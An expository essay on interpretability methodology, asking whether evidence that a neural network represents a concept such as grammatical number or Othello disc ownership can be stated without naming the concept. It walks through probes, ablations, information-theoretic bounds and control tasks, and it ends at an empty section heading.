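# Can the evidence that a neural network represents a concept be stated without naming the concept?

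## What it means to state the evidence without the concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside the network as well as the outputs themselves. Much of this work ends in a claim that a network represents some concept. For example, researchers have claimed that a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello represents which squares are black, white or empty. Researchers support such claims by measuring and changing large arrays of numbers, but the word "plural" comes from the researcher. This raises the question of how much of the evidence a researcher could state without the concept, and what the evidence would lose.

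Some concepts have no name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human language describes. Anyone who reports such a concept has to say what the evidence supports without naming the concept.

### Activations and how researchers study them

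A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the steps. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. In "The cat sat on the", for example, the vector for "sat" might encode that "cat" is the subject. The model computes its probabilities from the final layer's vector for the last token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position for one input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights, the parameters learned in training, stay fixed.

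An activation with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space. To measure an activation along a direction, a researcher multiplies each of the activation's numbers by the direction's matching number and adds up the products. The simplest directions are single coordinates, called units or neurons. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, which is why researchers now often look for directions that combine many neurons.

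A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a property of the input from the activations alone. In the Othello case, Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes used by Li and colleagues predicted the state of each of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

Unlike probes, the other common methods change the network's activations while it runs. In an ablation, the researcher replaces part of an activation with a reference value, such as zero or its average, and measures how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher replaces part of the activation on one input with its value on another input. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to an activation. This vector, *v*, is often the average activation on one set of inputs minus the average on a contrasting set. Adding it with strength α changes a new activation *h*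 to *h* + α*v*.

Goldstein and Levinstein give a hypothetical example of what a researcher could learn by editing a model's encoding. After the words "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". Suppose a researcher finds what looks like the model's encoding of grammatical number and changes it from plural to singular at the word "these". If the model now assigns a higher probability to "apple", the researcher has causal evidence that the model uses the encoding. A good probe score could not provide that evidence, because a probe may pick up information that the model ignores.

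### Two senses of "representation"

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. In this loose sense every layer of every network has representations, so saying that a network has them explains nothing about its behaviour. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend the usage as productive engineering vocabulary, and object only when writers use it to draw conclusions about what a model's internal states are about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more critical, arguing that the term is now used so liberally that it "no longer picks out an especially useful theoretical kind". Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained that almost anything causally relevant to the processing now passes for a representation.

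The explanatory sense, which philosophers of cognitive science use, is narrower. A representation in this sense is an internal state that stands for something, and the fact that it stands for that thing helps explain what the system does. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A direction in some layer might be a vehicle, and its content might be that the sentence's subject is plural. Later layers add and multiply the numbers that make up the vehicle, and a researcher cites the content to explain the result.

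Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes the vehicle of a representation to be the whole pattern of activations that a component produces over a task's inputs, because a single activation is informative only in comparison with the activations for other inputs. Harding also allows one vehicle to have several contents. Given "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, might use the same activations to encode the sentence's grammatical structure and whether each noun is singular or plural. A researcher who alters those activations to change a noun's number may then also disrupt the encoding of grammatical structure without noticing.

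Researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes means an internal component and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Even when it means a vehicle, it can refer to different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many components, few of them active at once) and the nodes of a circuit. Barez and colleagues include both vehicle and content in their definition of a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of a concept *c*. The definition names no particular concept, but a researcher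 must specify *c* to apply it.

Harding writes Z for the property that the network supposedly represents, the target concept, and proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents Z:

- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to get Z wrong.

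Harding also gives a formal version of each criterion, which researchers can test with probes and interventions. The criteria are meant as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. Misrepresentation is on the list because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. Perhaps it represents "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if a representation can be mistaken. Yetman's similar list of four conditions covers information and its use in behaviour but has no separate condition for error.

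None of these criteria requires the network to produce the word "plural". A network can use "greet" and "greets" correctly without ever outputting a grammatical term. If a chatbot answers "plural" when a user asks about a sentence, its answer does not show which activations determined the verb form it used. Goldstein and Levinstein say they are interested in a model's activations, not the text it produces, and Yetman notes that a system need not have introspective access to its own representations. The question here is whether researchers can state the evidence without naming the concept, not whether the model can name it.

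### Four places where the concept can occur

An experiment makes it easier to see where the concept comes in. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. The network had learned to predict words from Wikipedia text, with no special training in grammar. The researchers used templates to generate sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. They counted a sentence as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Then they set each unit to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

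Two units had unusually large effects when set to zero. Without unit 776, accuracy on "boys near the car" sentences, where the subject is plural and the noun next to the verb is singular, fell from 92.0 to 48.0 percent, roughly the level of guessing. Sentences with singular subjects showed no comparable loss. Removing unit 988 had the opposite effect: accuracy fell from 87.2 to 54.2 percent when the subject was singular and the nearer noun plural, but held up when the subject was plural. Lakretz and colleagues began calling 776 the "plural" unit and 988 the "singular" unit only after reporting these results.

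The concept of a plural subject appears most obviously in the claim, because anyone who calls unit 776 the plural unit is saying what it stands for.

The researchers also used the concept to choose the inputs. They sorted the sentences by whether the subject was singular or plural before the network processed any of them. In a probing experiment, researchers use the concept at the same stage to assign the labels that the probe learns to predict.

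The reported result can contain the concept too. Lakretz and colleagues report that ablating unit 776 significantly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural. They could have reported the same measurement as a 44-point drop in accuracy on one file of sentences and almost no drop on another. But "accuracy" still depends on the concept, because the correct verb form is by definition the one that agrees with the subject in number. A report that avoided the concept altogether would have to give the probabilities of particular words after particular strings.

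Finally, concluding from these numbers that unit 776 represents plurality requires two assumptions, both of which contain the concept. One is that plurality is what matters about the damaged sentences. The other is that the ablation did its damage by removing information about plurality and not by disrupting something else. The experiment gives a reason to examine both assumptions closely, since the network could still handle the easiest sentences, with nothing or only an adverb or two between subject and verb, after losing either unit. Lakretz and colleagues also found that a linear model could read the subject's number from the rest of the network for several words after the subject, and their fuller name for 776 and 988 is "long-range" number units.

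A researcher can leave the concept out of one step of a study and still depend on it in another. Lakretz and colleagues, for example, searched all the units without guessing in advance which one would matter for plural subjects, but they tested each unit on sentences already sorted by grammatical number. Showing that the evidence does not depend on the concept therefore takes more than finding one sentence in a paper that leaves out the word.

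### Three ways of leaving the name out

Replacing the word "plural" is not enough to remove the concept from a statement of the evidence. "More than one" is a synonym, and "property 7" still depends on the concept if its labels come from a linguist who looked for plural subjects. A replacement has to be defined without using the concept, and logic and the philosophy of science offer three candidates.

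Serious evidence supports the claim "this layer represents whether the subject is plural", made about a layer of BERT. Lasri and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that BERT's activations at every layer leave almost no uncertainty about the number of nouns and verbs, and treated how BERT uses this information as a further question. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that changing activations along a linear encoding of subject number predictably affects how accurately BERT conjugates verbs. They also found that the encoding moves from the position of the subject to the position of the missing verb in the upper layers, so "this layer" is short for a layer at a certain position.

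A statement by extension replaces the concept with a list of the cases that fall under it. The claim about BERT becomes roughly that the activation at this layer falls on one side of a boundary for every sentence in list A and on the other side for every sentence in list B. Moving an activation across the boundary also makes the model favour the verbs in list C over those in list D. List A would contain "the boys near the car", list B "the boy near the car", and lists C and D forms like "greet" and "greets". A reader who knew no grammar could check every part of this claim. But the lists are finite, and "plural" also applies to sentences that nobody has written yet. The lists may also fit a second concept equally well. In the basic templates of Lakretz and colleagues, the subject is always the first noun, so a list of sentences with plural subjects is also a list of sentences whose first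 noun is plural.

A designation identifies an internal structure by its coordinates, or by the procedure that finds it, without specifying what it represents. "Unit 776" is a designation, while "the plural unit" is an interpretation. The claim about BERT already designates the layer with the words "this layer". The rest can be restated in the same way: adding the vector with these coordinates at this layer and position raises the probability of these verb forms by this much. This version keeps all the evidence about the structure and omits only what it represents. Designations vary in how free they are of the concept. A list of coordinates makes no reference to grammar. "The difference between the average activations on plural and on singular sentences" identifies a vector just as exactly, but computing it requires knowing which sentences are plural.

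A Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the William Ramsey whom Yetman cites), is a theory in which "there is something that" replaces a theoretical term. In this form, and with Harding's criteria, the claim about BERT is that there is a property of sentences such that the activations at this layer carry information about it, the model uses that information to choose a verb form, and an activation can misrepresent it. Anyone who asserts this is committed to such a property existing but does not say which property it is.

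A Ramsey sentence of this form risks being true too easily. One property of an input sentence is which side of the boundary the layer's activation falls on. The activations carry perfect information about this property, and the model may well use it. Only the clause about error rules it out, because an activation cannot be wrong about which side of the boundary it is on. That clause does not rule out the property "the first noun is plural", because an activation can be wrong about that, just as it can be wrong about the number of the subject. To exclude this second property, the Ramsey sentence would have to include more of the surrounding theory, such as what the model does when the first noun is not the subject. The researcher would then have to describe those cases without using the concept of a subject.

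## Probes and the labels they are trained on

Researchers use probes to test Harding's first criterion, that the activations carry information about the target concept Z. The concept enters a probing experiment through the labels, which can be just 0s and 1s. A probe's score is therefore an obvious candidate for evidence of representation that can be stated without naming the concept.

### From labels to a score

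The researcher first collects inputs and labels each one for Z. For example, the words "cats", "dogs", "cars" and "books" get the label 1, and "cat", "dog", "car" and "book" get the label 0. The researcher then runs each word through the network and records the activation at the layer of interest. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose these have two, and the network computes (1, 1) for each word in the first group and (−1, −1) for each word in the second.

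The probe turns an activation into a probability for each label. A linear probe computes a score *t* by measuring the activation along a direction, whose two numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂, are the probe's weights. The probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + e^−*t*), so a score of 0 gives 50 percent and a score of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss and leaves the network unchanged. To compute this loss, the researcher takes the negative logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability that the probe gave to each correct label, then averages over the training words. If training stops when *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2, the probe gives every correct label 88 percent, and the loss is 0.18 bits.

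Finally, the researcher tests the probe on labelled inputs not used in training, such as "maps", "lamps", "map" and "lamp". Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss on the test set is below some threshold. Many papers instead report accuracy, the share of inputs for which the probe ranks the correct label first.

A full study trains many probes. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova et al., 2021) presents software that automates the process. For *n* sets of activations, *m* sets of labels, *z* kinds of probe and *k* settings of each kind, there are *n* × *m* × *z* × *k* probes. The software needs a file of activations and a file of labels. It would run just as well if the researcher replaced "plural" and "singular" in the label file with two arbitrary symbols.

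### From the loss to information

The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about an input's label before anyone looks at the activation. Two equally common labels give an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation *h*. The mutual information is the difference:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly for a real network, because the calculation requires the true probability *p* of each label given each activation. A probe supplies its own probabilities, *q*. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how the two are related:

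expected cross-entropy loss = H(Z|h) + average KL(*p*‖*q*)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from *p*. It is zero when they agree and is never negative. The probe's expected loss therefore cannot be smaller than H(Z|h), and subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives a minimum for the mutual information:

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected cross-entropy loss

In the miniature experiment, a loss of 0.18 bits would mean that the activations carry at least 0.82 of the possible 1 bit. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimate H(Z) at 3.61 bits. Their probe on BERT's activations had a loss of 0.23 bits, which puts the mutual information at 3.38 bits or more. Both figures are estimates, because the expected loss is an average over all inputs and a test set contains only a sample of them.

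Harding uses this bound to make the Information criterion operational. In this version, a pattern of activations bears information about Z if and only if researchers can find a successful probe for Z. If the probe's loss is below the threshold, the mutual information must be above a second threshold, which depends on H(Z).

No concept appears in these formulas. Z is a variable whose values are labels, and renaming the labels, even swapping all the zeros and ones, does not change the mutual information.

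### Why the result depends on the class of probes

Without a limit on the probe, however, the criterion is far too easy to satisfy, because a probe could find information about any property that the sentence determines. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Their proof assumes only that BERT never computes the same vector for two different sentences or positions. A sufficiently powerful function could then recover the sentence from the vectors and compute each word's part of speech or the number of vowels in the sentence.

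Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the problem with a representation that assigns each sentence its own integer. The integers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, but are much less useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded, more pessimistically, that a perfect probe reveals facts about language and none about the activations, but they also called for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract the information.

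Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a measure. Their example is a set of encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. The messages have high mutual information with the plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a class V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. They define H_V(Z|h) as the lowest expected loss that a member of V can achieve, and H_V(Z) as the lowest it can achieve without seeing the activation. The usable information is the difference:

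I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

If V, the class of functions allowed for prediction, contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message about someone's plans doesn't increase its mutual information with those plans, but it lets an ordinary reader predict them. The layers of a network may similarly make parts of speech easier to predict.

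Usable information can be zero even when mutual information is as high as possible. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding may have high total but low usable information. For example, suppose the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label 1, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label 0, and all four are equally common. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no straight line separates the two groups, so the best linear probe can only assign each label a probability of 50 percent. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero, although a probe with a hidden layer can get every label right.

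A careful report of a probing result includes the class of probes the researcher allowed, for example by stating that a linear function of this layer's activations predicts these labels with this loss. Specifying the class doesn't require naming a concept, because a class of functions can be described purely mathematically. But it does introduce a hypothesis, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues describe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Harding wants the probes to resemble functions that the later layers could plausibly compute. Only interventions can show whether the network actually uses the information a probe extracts.

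### Control tasks and the problem of memorisation

Many English words have the same part of speech in nearly every sentence. A probe could therefore do well by learning which tag goes with each word, even if the network represented nothing about grammar. Pimentel and colleagues found that word vectors that don't change with the sentence left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, not much more than the 0.23 bits left by BERT's activations.

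Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model released in 2018, using the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, kept that tag in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. A random tag has no connection with grammar, so the probe has to identify the word from the activation and memorise its tag. If they had drawn a new random tag for each occurrence, no probe could have predicted the test tags better than chance.

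They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent and percentage points, were as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
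| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the larger ones memorise random tags nearly as well as they predict real ones. The larger probes' scores on the real tags are therefore weaker evidence that ELMo has organised its activations by part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not lose credit for it. They also point out that the control task removes ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 percent on them, which made it look like the least selective probe compared, although other tests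 in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe that helps predict them, which does not require tuning a probe for selectivity. These objections are to ranking probes by selectivity, and a control task can still show how much of a score memorisation could explain.

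Hewitt and Liang also found that ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps the probe was more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity is easier to read there.

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, estimates how much usable information an activation adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone, here the vector that a word has regardless of context, and another on the baseline together with the activation, then take the difference in performance. When they instead subtracted the baseline's score from that of a probe on the activation alone, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags and the second had 0.16.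 Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent gap between the layers came from information that the word alone already supplied.

Control tasks are still used, sometimes with random labels designed to catch a different shortcut. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns one random part-of-speech tag to each distinct word, as the original control tasks did. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through the training of two language models and used selectivity to measure how well a linear probe can decode each one. For properties that belong to pairs or triples of tokens, they assigned a random label to each distinct pair or triple. They also measured how sensitive the model's loss is to changes within the subspace that a probe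 identifies, using a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as a baseline.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting a state's position. One control tests how well probes can do this by giving all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Position alone therefore cannot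 explain the probes' success, but the researchers could rule it out only because they had thought to test for it.

### One set of labels, two concepts

The miniature experiment has a shortcut of its own. Its labels fit the concept "plural", but they fit "ends in s" just as well. The same is true of the test words "maps", "lamps", "map" and "lamp", so testing on unseen words did nothing to separate the two. The researcher needs words on which the concepts disagree:

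| Word | Activation | Label for "plural" | Label for "ends in s" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| mice | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| children | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| bus | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| glass | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

In this invented network, the first number follows plurality and the second follows spelling. Training determined only the sum of the probe's weights, so (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same loss on the training words. On the new words, weights of (2, 0) give "mice" a score of 2, which groups it with "cats", while weights of (0, 2) give it a score of −2, which groups it with "cat". Weights of (1, 1) give all four new words a score of 0, which puts them in neither group.

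Suppose that training produced the weights (2, 0), and that list A contains the words "cats", "dogs", "cars" and "books" and list B contains their singulars. The statement "this probe separates list A from list B" is true, but it would also be true of a probe with weights (0, 2), which responds only to spelling. The researcher can extend the statement without naming a concept by adding that the probe puts "mice" and "children" with list A and "bus" and "glass" with list B. But the lists do not determine whether those four answers are correct. The probe gets all four right, with a loss of 0.18 bits, if Z is "plural", and all four wrong, with a loss of 3.07 bits, if Z is "ends in s". To score the probe on new words, the researcher needs a rule for labelling them, such as "plural" or "ends in s".

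The researcher also has to keep the probe fixed while applying the rule. On the four new words alone, the labels for "plural" are the opposite of the labels for "ends in s". Swapping zeros and ones doesn't change mutual information, so a new probe trained on those words could succeed for either concept. Over all twelve words (the eight training words and the four in the table), the activations carry 1 bit about each concept and satisfy Harding's Information criterion for both. Testing the original probe on the new words shows which of the two concepts it tracks.

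Testing on the other four words would be more informative if the network's activations contained only the second number, the one for the final "s". Those activations would carry 1 bit about plurality on the eight training words but only 0.08 bits over all twelve, because the other four break the link between plurality and the final "s".

Selectivity does not help with this problem. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". In the miniature experiment, though, accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on random labels both stay the same whether the researcher calls the property "plural" or "ends in s", so selectivity, which is the difference between them, stays the same too. A control task can show that a probe has not merely memorised individual words, but it cannot distinguish between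 two general rules that give the test words the same labels.

Conditional probing can distinguish plurality from spelling if the researcher uses spelling as the baseline. On the training words, whether a word ends in "s" already predicts every label, so the activations add no information. Over all twelve words, spelling leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about plurality, and the activations of the invented network remove all of it, so they carry information about plurality that spelling does not. Again, the researcher has to suspect spelling before choosing it as the baseline.

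Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten probes with a hidden layer, and compared their mistakes. The probes with a hidden layer often confused the tag for singular proper nouns with the tag for plural ones. Their errors included "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." and the company name "Dataproducts", both of which the Treebank tags as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that these more flexible probes combined the final "s", a misleading sign of plurality, with evidence that the word was a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that probes with a hidden layer are more accurate overall, and that a researcher who uses a weaker probe is more likely to misjudge what the activations contain. Both sides assume that tagging "Systems" as plural was a mistake, and they base this on the Treebank rather than on the probe or the activations.

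### Would a longer list do as well as the rule?

The researcher could respond by making the lists longer. If "mice" and "children" are added to list A and "bus" and "glass" to list B, "ends in s" no longer separates them. With enough words, perhaps the lists could replace the concept.

The twelve words still fit concepts other than plural. For example, a dictionary would not use any word in list A as a main entry, but it would use every word in list B. "Walked" and "scissors" would distinguish this concept from plural, because "walked" is neither a main entry nor plural, while "scissors" is both. The researcher can add these two words and then look for the next concept that fits. There are more than a million ways to divide any 20 words not yet on the lists between A and B, all consistent with the lists so far.

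Longer lists rule out rivals, and in practice a large and varied collection of text rules out many that no researcher has thought of. But each new word needs a label before it can go on a list, so growing the lists depends on the concept at every step. The researcher put "mice" in list A because it is plural, and chose it because its spelling does not show that it is plural.

Pimentel and colleagues describe a probe that only stores a list of the training words and their labels. It returns the stored label for a word on the list and the most common label for any other word. No probe could do better on Hewitt and Liang's control task, where the label of one word gives no information about the label of another. An ordinary test set may hardly reveal that the probe can only guess at new words. One of Hewitt and Liang's probes reached 94.1 percent on random tags, which is possible only if the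 great majority of the words in the test sentences had also occurred in training. A high score on such a test mostly shows that the probe can label familiar words in new sentences.

The objection succeeds when the list can be complete. Suppose a network reads one English letter at a time, and a researcher claims that its activations carry information about which letters are vowels. The researcher could replace "vowel" with "a, e, i, o or u" and lose none of the evidence, because the list covers every case, leaving none for a rule to decide. Harding's formal definitions also allow a complete list in principle, since for simplicity they treat a task as a finite set of inputs, each with its true labels. But a finite set can be far too large to write down. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and even if only a tiny fraction of these are sentences, nobody could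 list the ones with plural subjects.

A researcher who cannot complete the list needs a procedure for labelling the remaining cases, but describing that procedure does not always require mentioning the concept. Wang and colleagues, for example, probe for the logarithm of a token's probability in a particular collection of text, which a computer can calculate by counting. A line of code can check whether a word ends in "s". Plurality has no comparably simple test, because of words like "mice" and because "sheep" can be singular or plural depending on the sentence. The researcher could still identify a procedure by its source, reporting that the activations predict the tags that the Treebank's annotators assign. As long as the annotators are willing to label new sentences, this covers cases that are not on any list, and the researcher never has to mention plurality.

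The drawback of defining Z as whatever tag the annotators assign is that the annotators can no longer be wrong. "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." is then singular because they tagged it as singular, and a probe that tags it as plural has made an error. Someone might object that "systems" is a plural noun even in the name of a single company, so the probe's tag was reasonable. The two sides would have to discuss what "plural" means to settle the disagreement.

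## When the same activations fit more than one concept

A single word like "mice" is enough to separate "plural" from "ends in s". In real networks, researchers have had to choose between concepts that are harder to tell apart. In 2022, probing results suggested that a network trained on Othello moves represents the board nonlinearly. In 2023, other researchers probed the same network with different labels for the squares and found a linear representation. Probes that seem to detect true statements raise a similar problem, and researchers still disagree about which concept these probes detect.

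### Two ways to label an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which squares are black.

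In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Their main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens and was given no information about the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

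Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A short computer program can work out these labels from the moves. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4 percent at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7 percent. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

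Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. The best accuracies at any layer, in percent, were as follows:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
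| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6 |

The representation therefore appeared nonlinear because of the labels the first group had chosen. Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network, since a person looking at a board naturally sorts the pieces into black and white.

### Why a linear probe separates the labels and total information does not

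Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. For an occupied square, let *r* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *p* be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The product *r* × *p* is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Suppose that a network's activations contain just these two numbers:

| Owner | Next to move | Activation (*r*, *p*) | Colour |
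|---|---|---|---|
| mine | black | (1, 1) | black |
| theirs | white | (−1, −1) | black |
| mine | white | (1, −1) | white |
| theirs | black | (−1, 1) | white |

The linear probe in the discussion of usable information failed on these same four activations. Here a linear probe succeeds for ownership, because the first number alone separates mine from theirs, but fails for colour. A probe with a hidden layer succeeds for colour too, because it can in effect multiply the two numbers. If the network instead stored a disc's colour and whose turn it is, a linear probe would succeed for colour and fail for ownership.

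Mutual information cannot distinguish these two networks. If the activations determine whose turn it is, they leave the same uncertainty about a disc's colour as about its owner. The mutual information for colour and owner can then differ only if one set of labels is harder to guess without the activations, and that depends on the games, not on the network.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors on simple features of the input that recorded which player had placed each disc but no later change of colour. When the labels were black, white or empty, these predictors were right 80 percent of the time and the linear probe 74 percent in this comparison. When the labels were mine, theirs or empty, the predictors were right 81 percent of the time and the linear probe 99 percent. The linear probe for ownership must therefore have used information about captured discs, whereas who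 placed each disc is enough to explain the accuracy of the linear probe for colour.

A probe's success is more ambiguous when the probe has a hidden layer. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the possibility of a probe recovering the list of moves from the activations, learning the rules of Othello, and working out the board by itself. A probe for colour would have a much simpler task, because it would only need to multiply ownership by turn. Its low error rate does not show that any later layer of Othello-GPT does this multiplication.

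Both groups also changed the network's activations to test whether it uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for the new label, which reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10.

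We can't tell from the error counts alone which labels are better. In any given position, turning a black disc white also changes its owner, so the legal moves on the altered board are the same under either description. But the same vector for "mine" worked whichever colour was about to move. Someone describing it in terms of colour would have to say that it makes a disc black on black's turns and white on white's turns. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the move sequence, attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. Ownership also suits the task, since a network can compute the legal moves from who owns each disc, without using colour.

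### What the concept contributes to the Othello evidence

A researcher could report the probing results without using the words "mine" and "black". Suppose program A takes a list of moves and prints "black", "white" or "empty" for each square, and program B prints "mine", "theirs" or "empty". Replacing these words with arbitrary symbols would not change the results. The researcher could then report that a linear probe matches program B on 99.6 percent of squares and program A on only 75.0 percent. The programs also supply labels for games nobody has played yet, which a finite list of examples does not.

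This report leaves out the concept's name but still depends on the distinction the concept draws. The activations were the same in 2022 and 2023, and further testing with program A would never have revealed that a linear probe could match program B. Someone had to think of classifying the discs by owner. The evidence here concerns a relation between the activations and a particular way of labelling inputs, and the concept led researchers to that labelling.

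Program B doesn't determine a unique concept either. A disc is mine if I was the last player to place or flip it, except for any of the four starting discs that nobody has flipped. On the other 60 squares, "mine" and "last placed or flipped by me" give the same label in every possible game, so no test set could be used to tell them apart there. A researcher can claim that the network encodes the output of program B without choosing between them, but needs evidence besides the probe's accuracy to claim that the network represents ownership and not the history of the disc.

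Whether an encoding is linear also depends on which concept it is taken to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity in Newton's law. They suggest that which of these is the natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

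### Further descriptions of the same board

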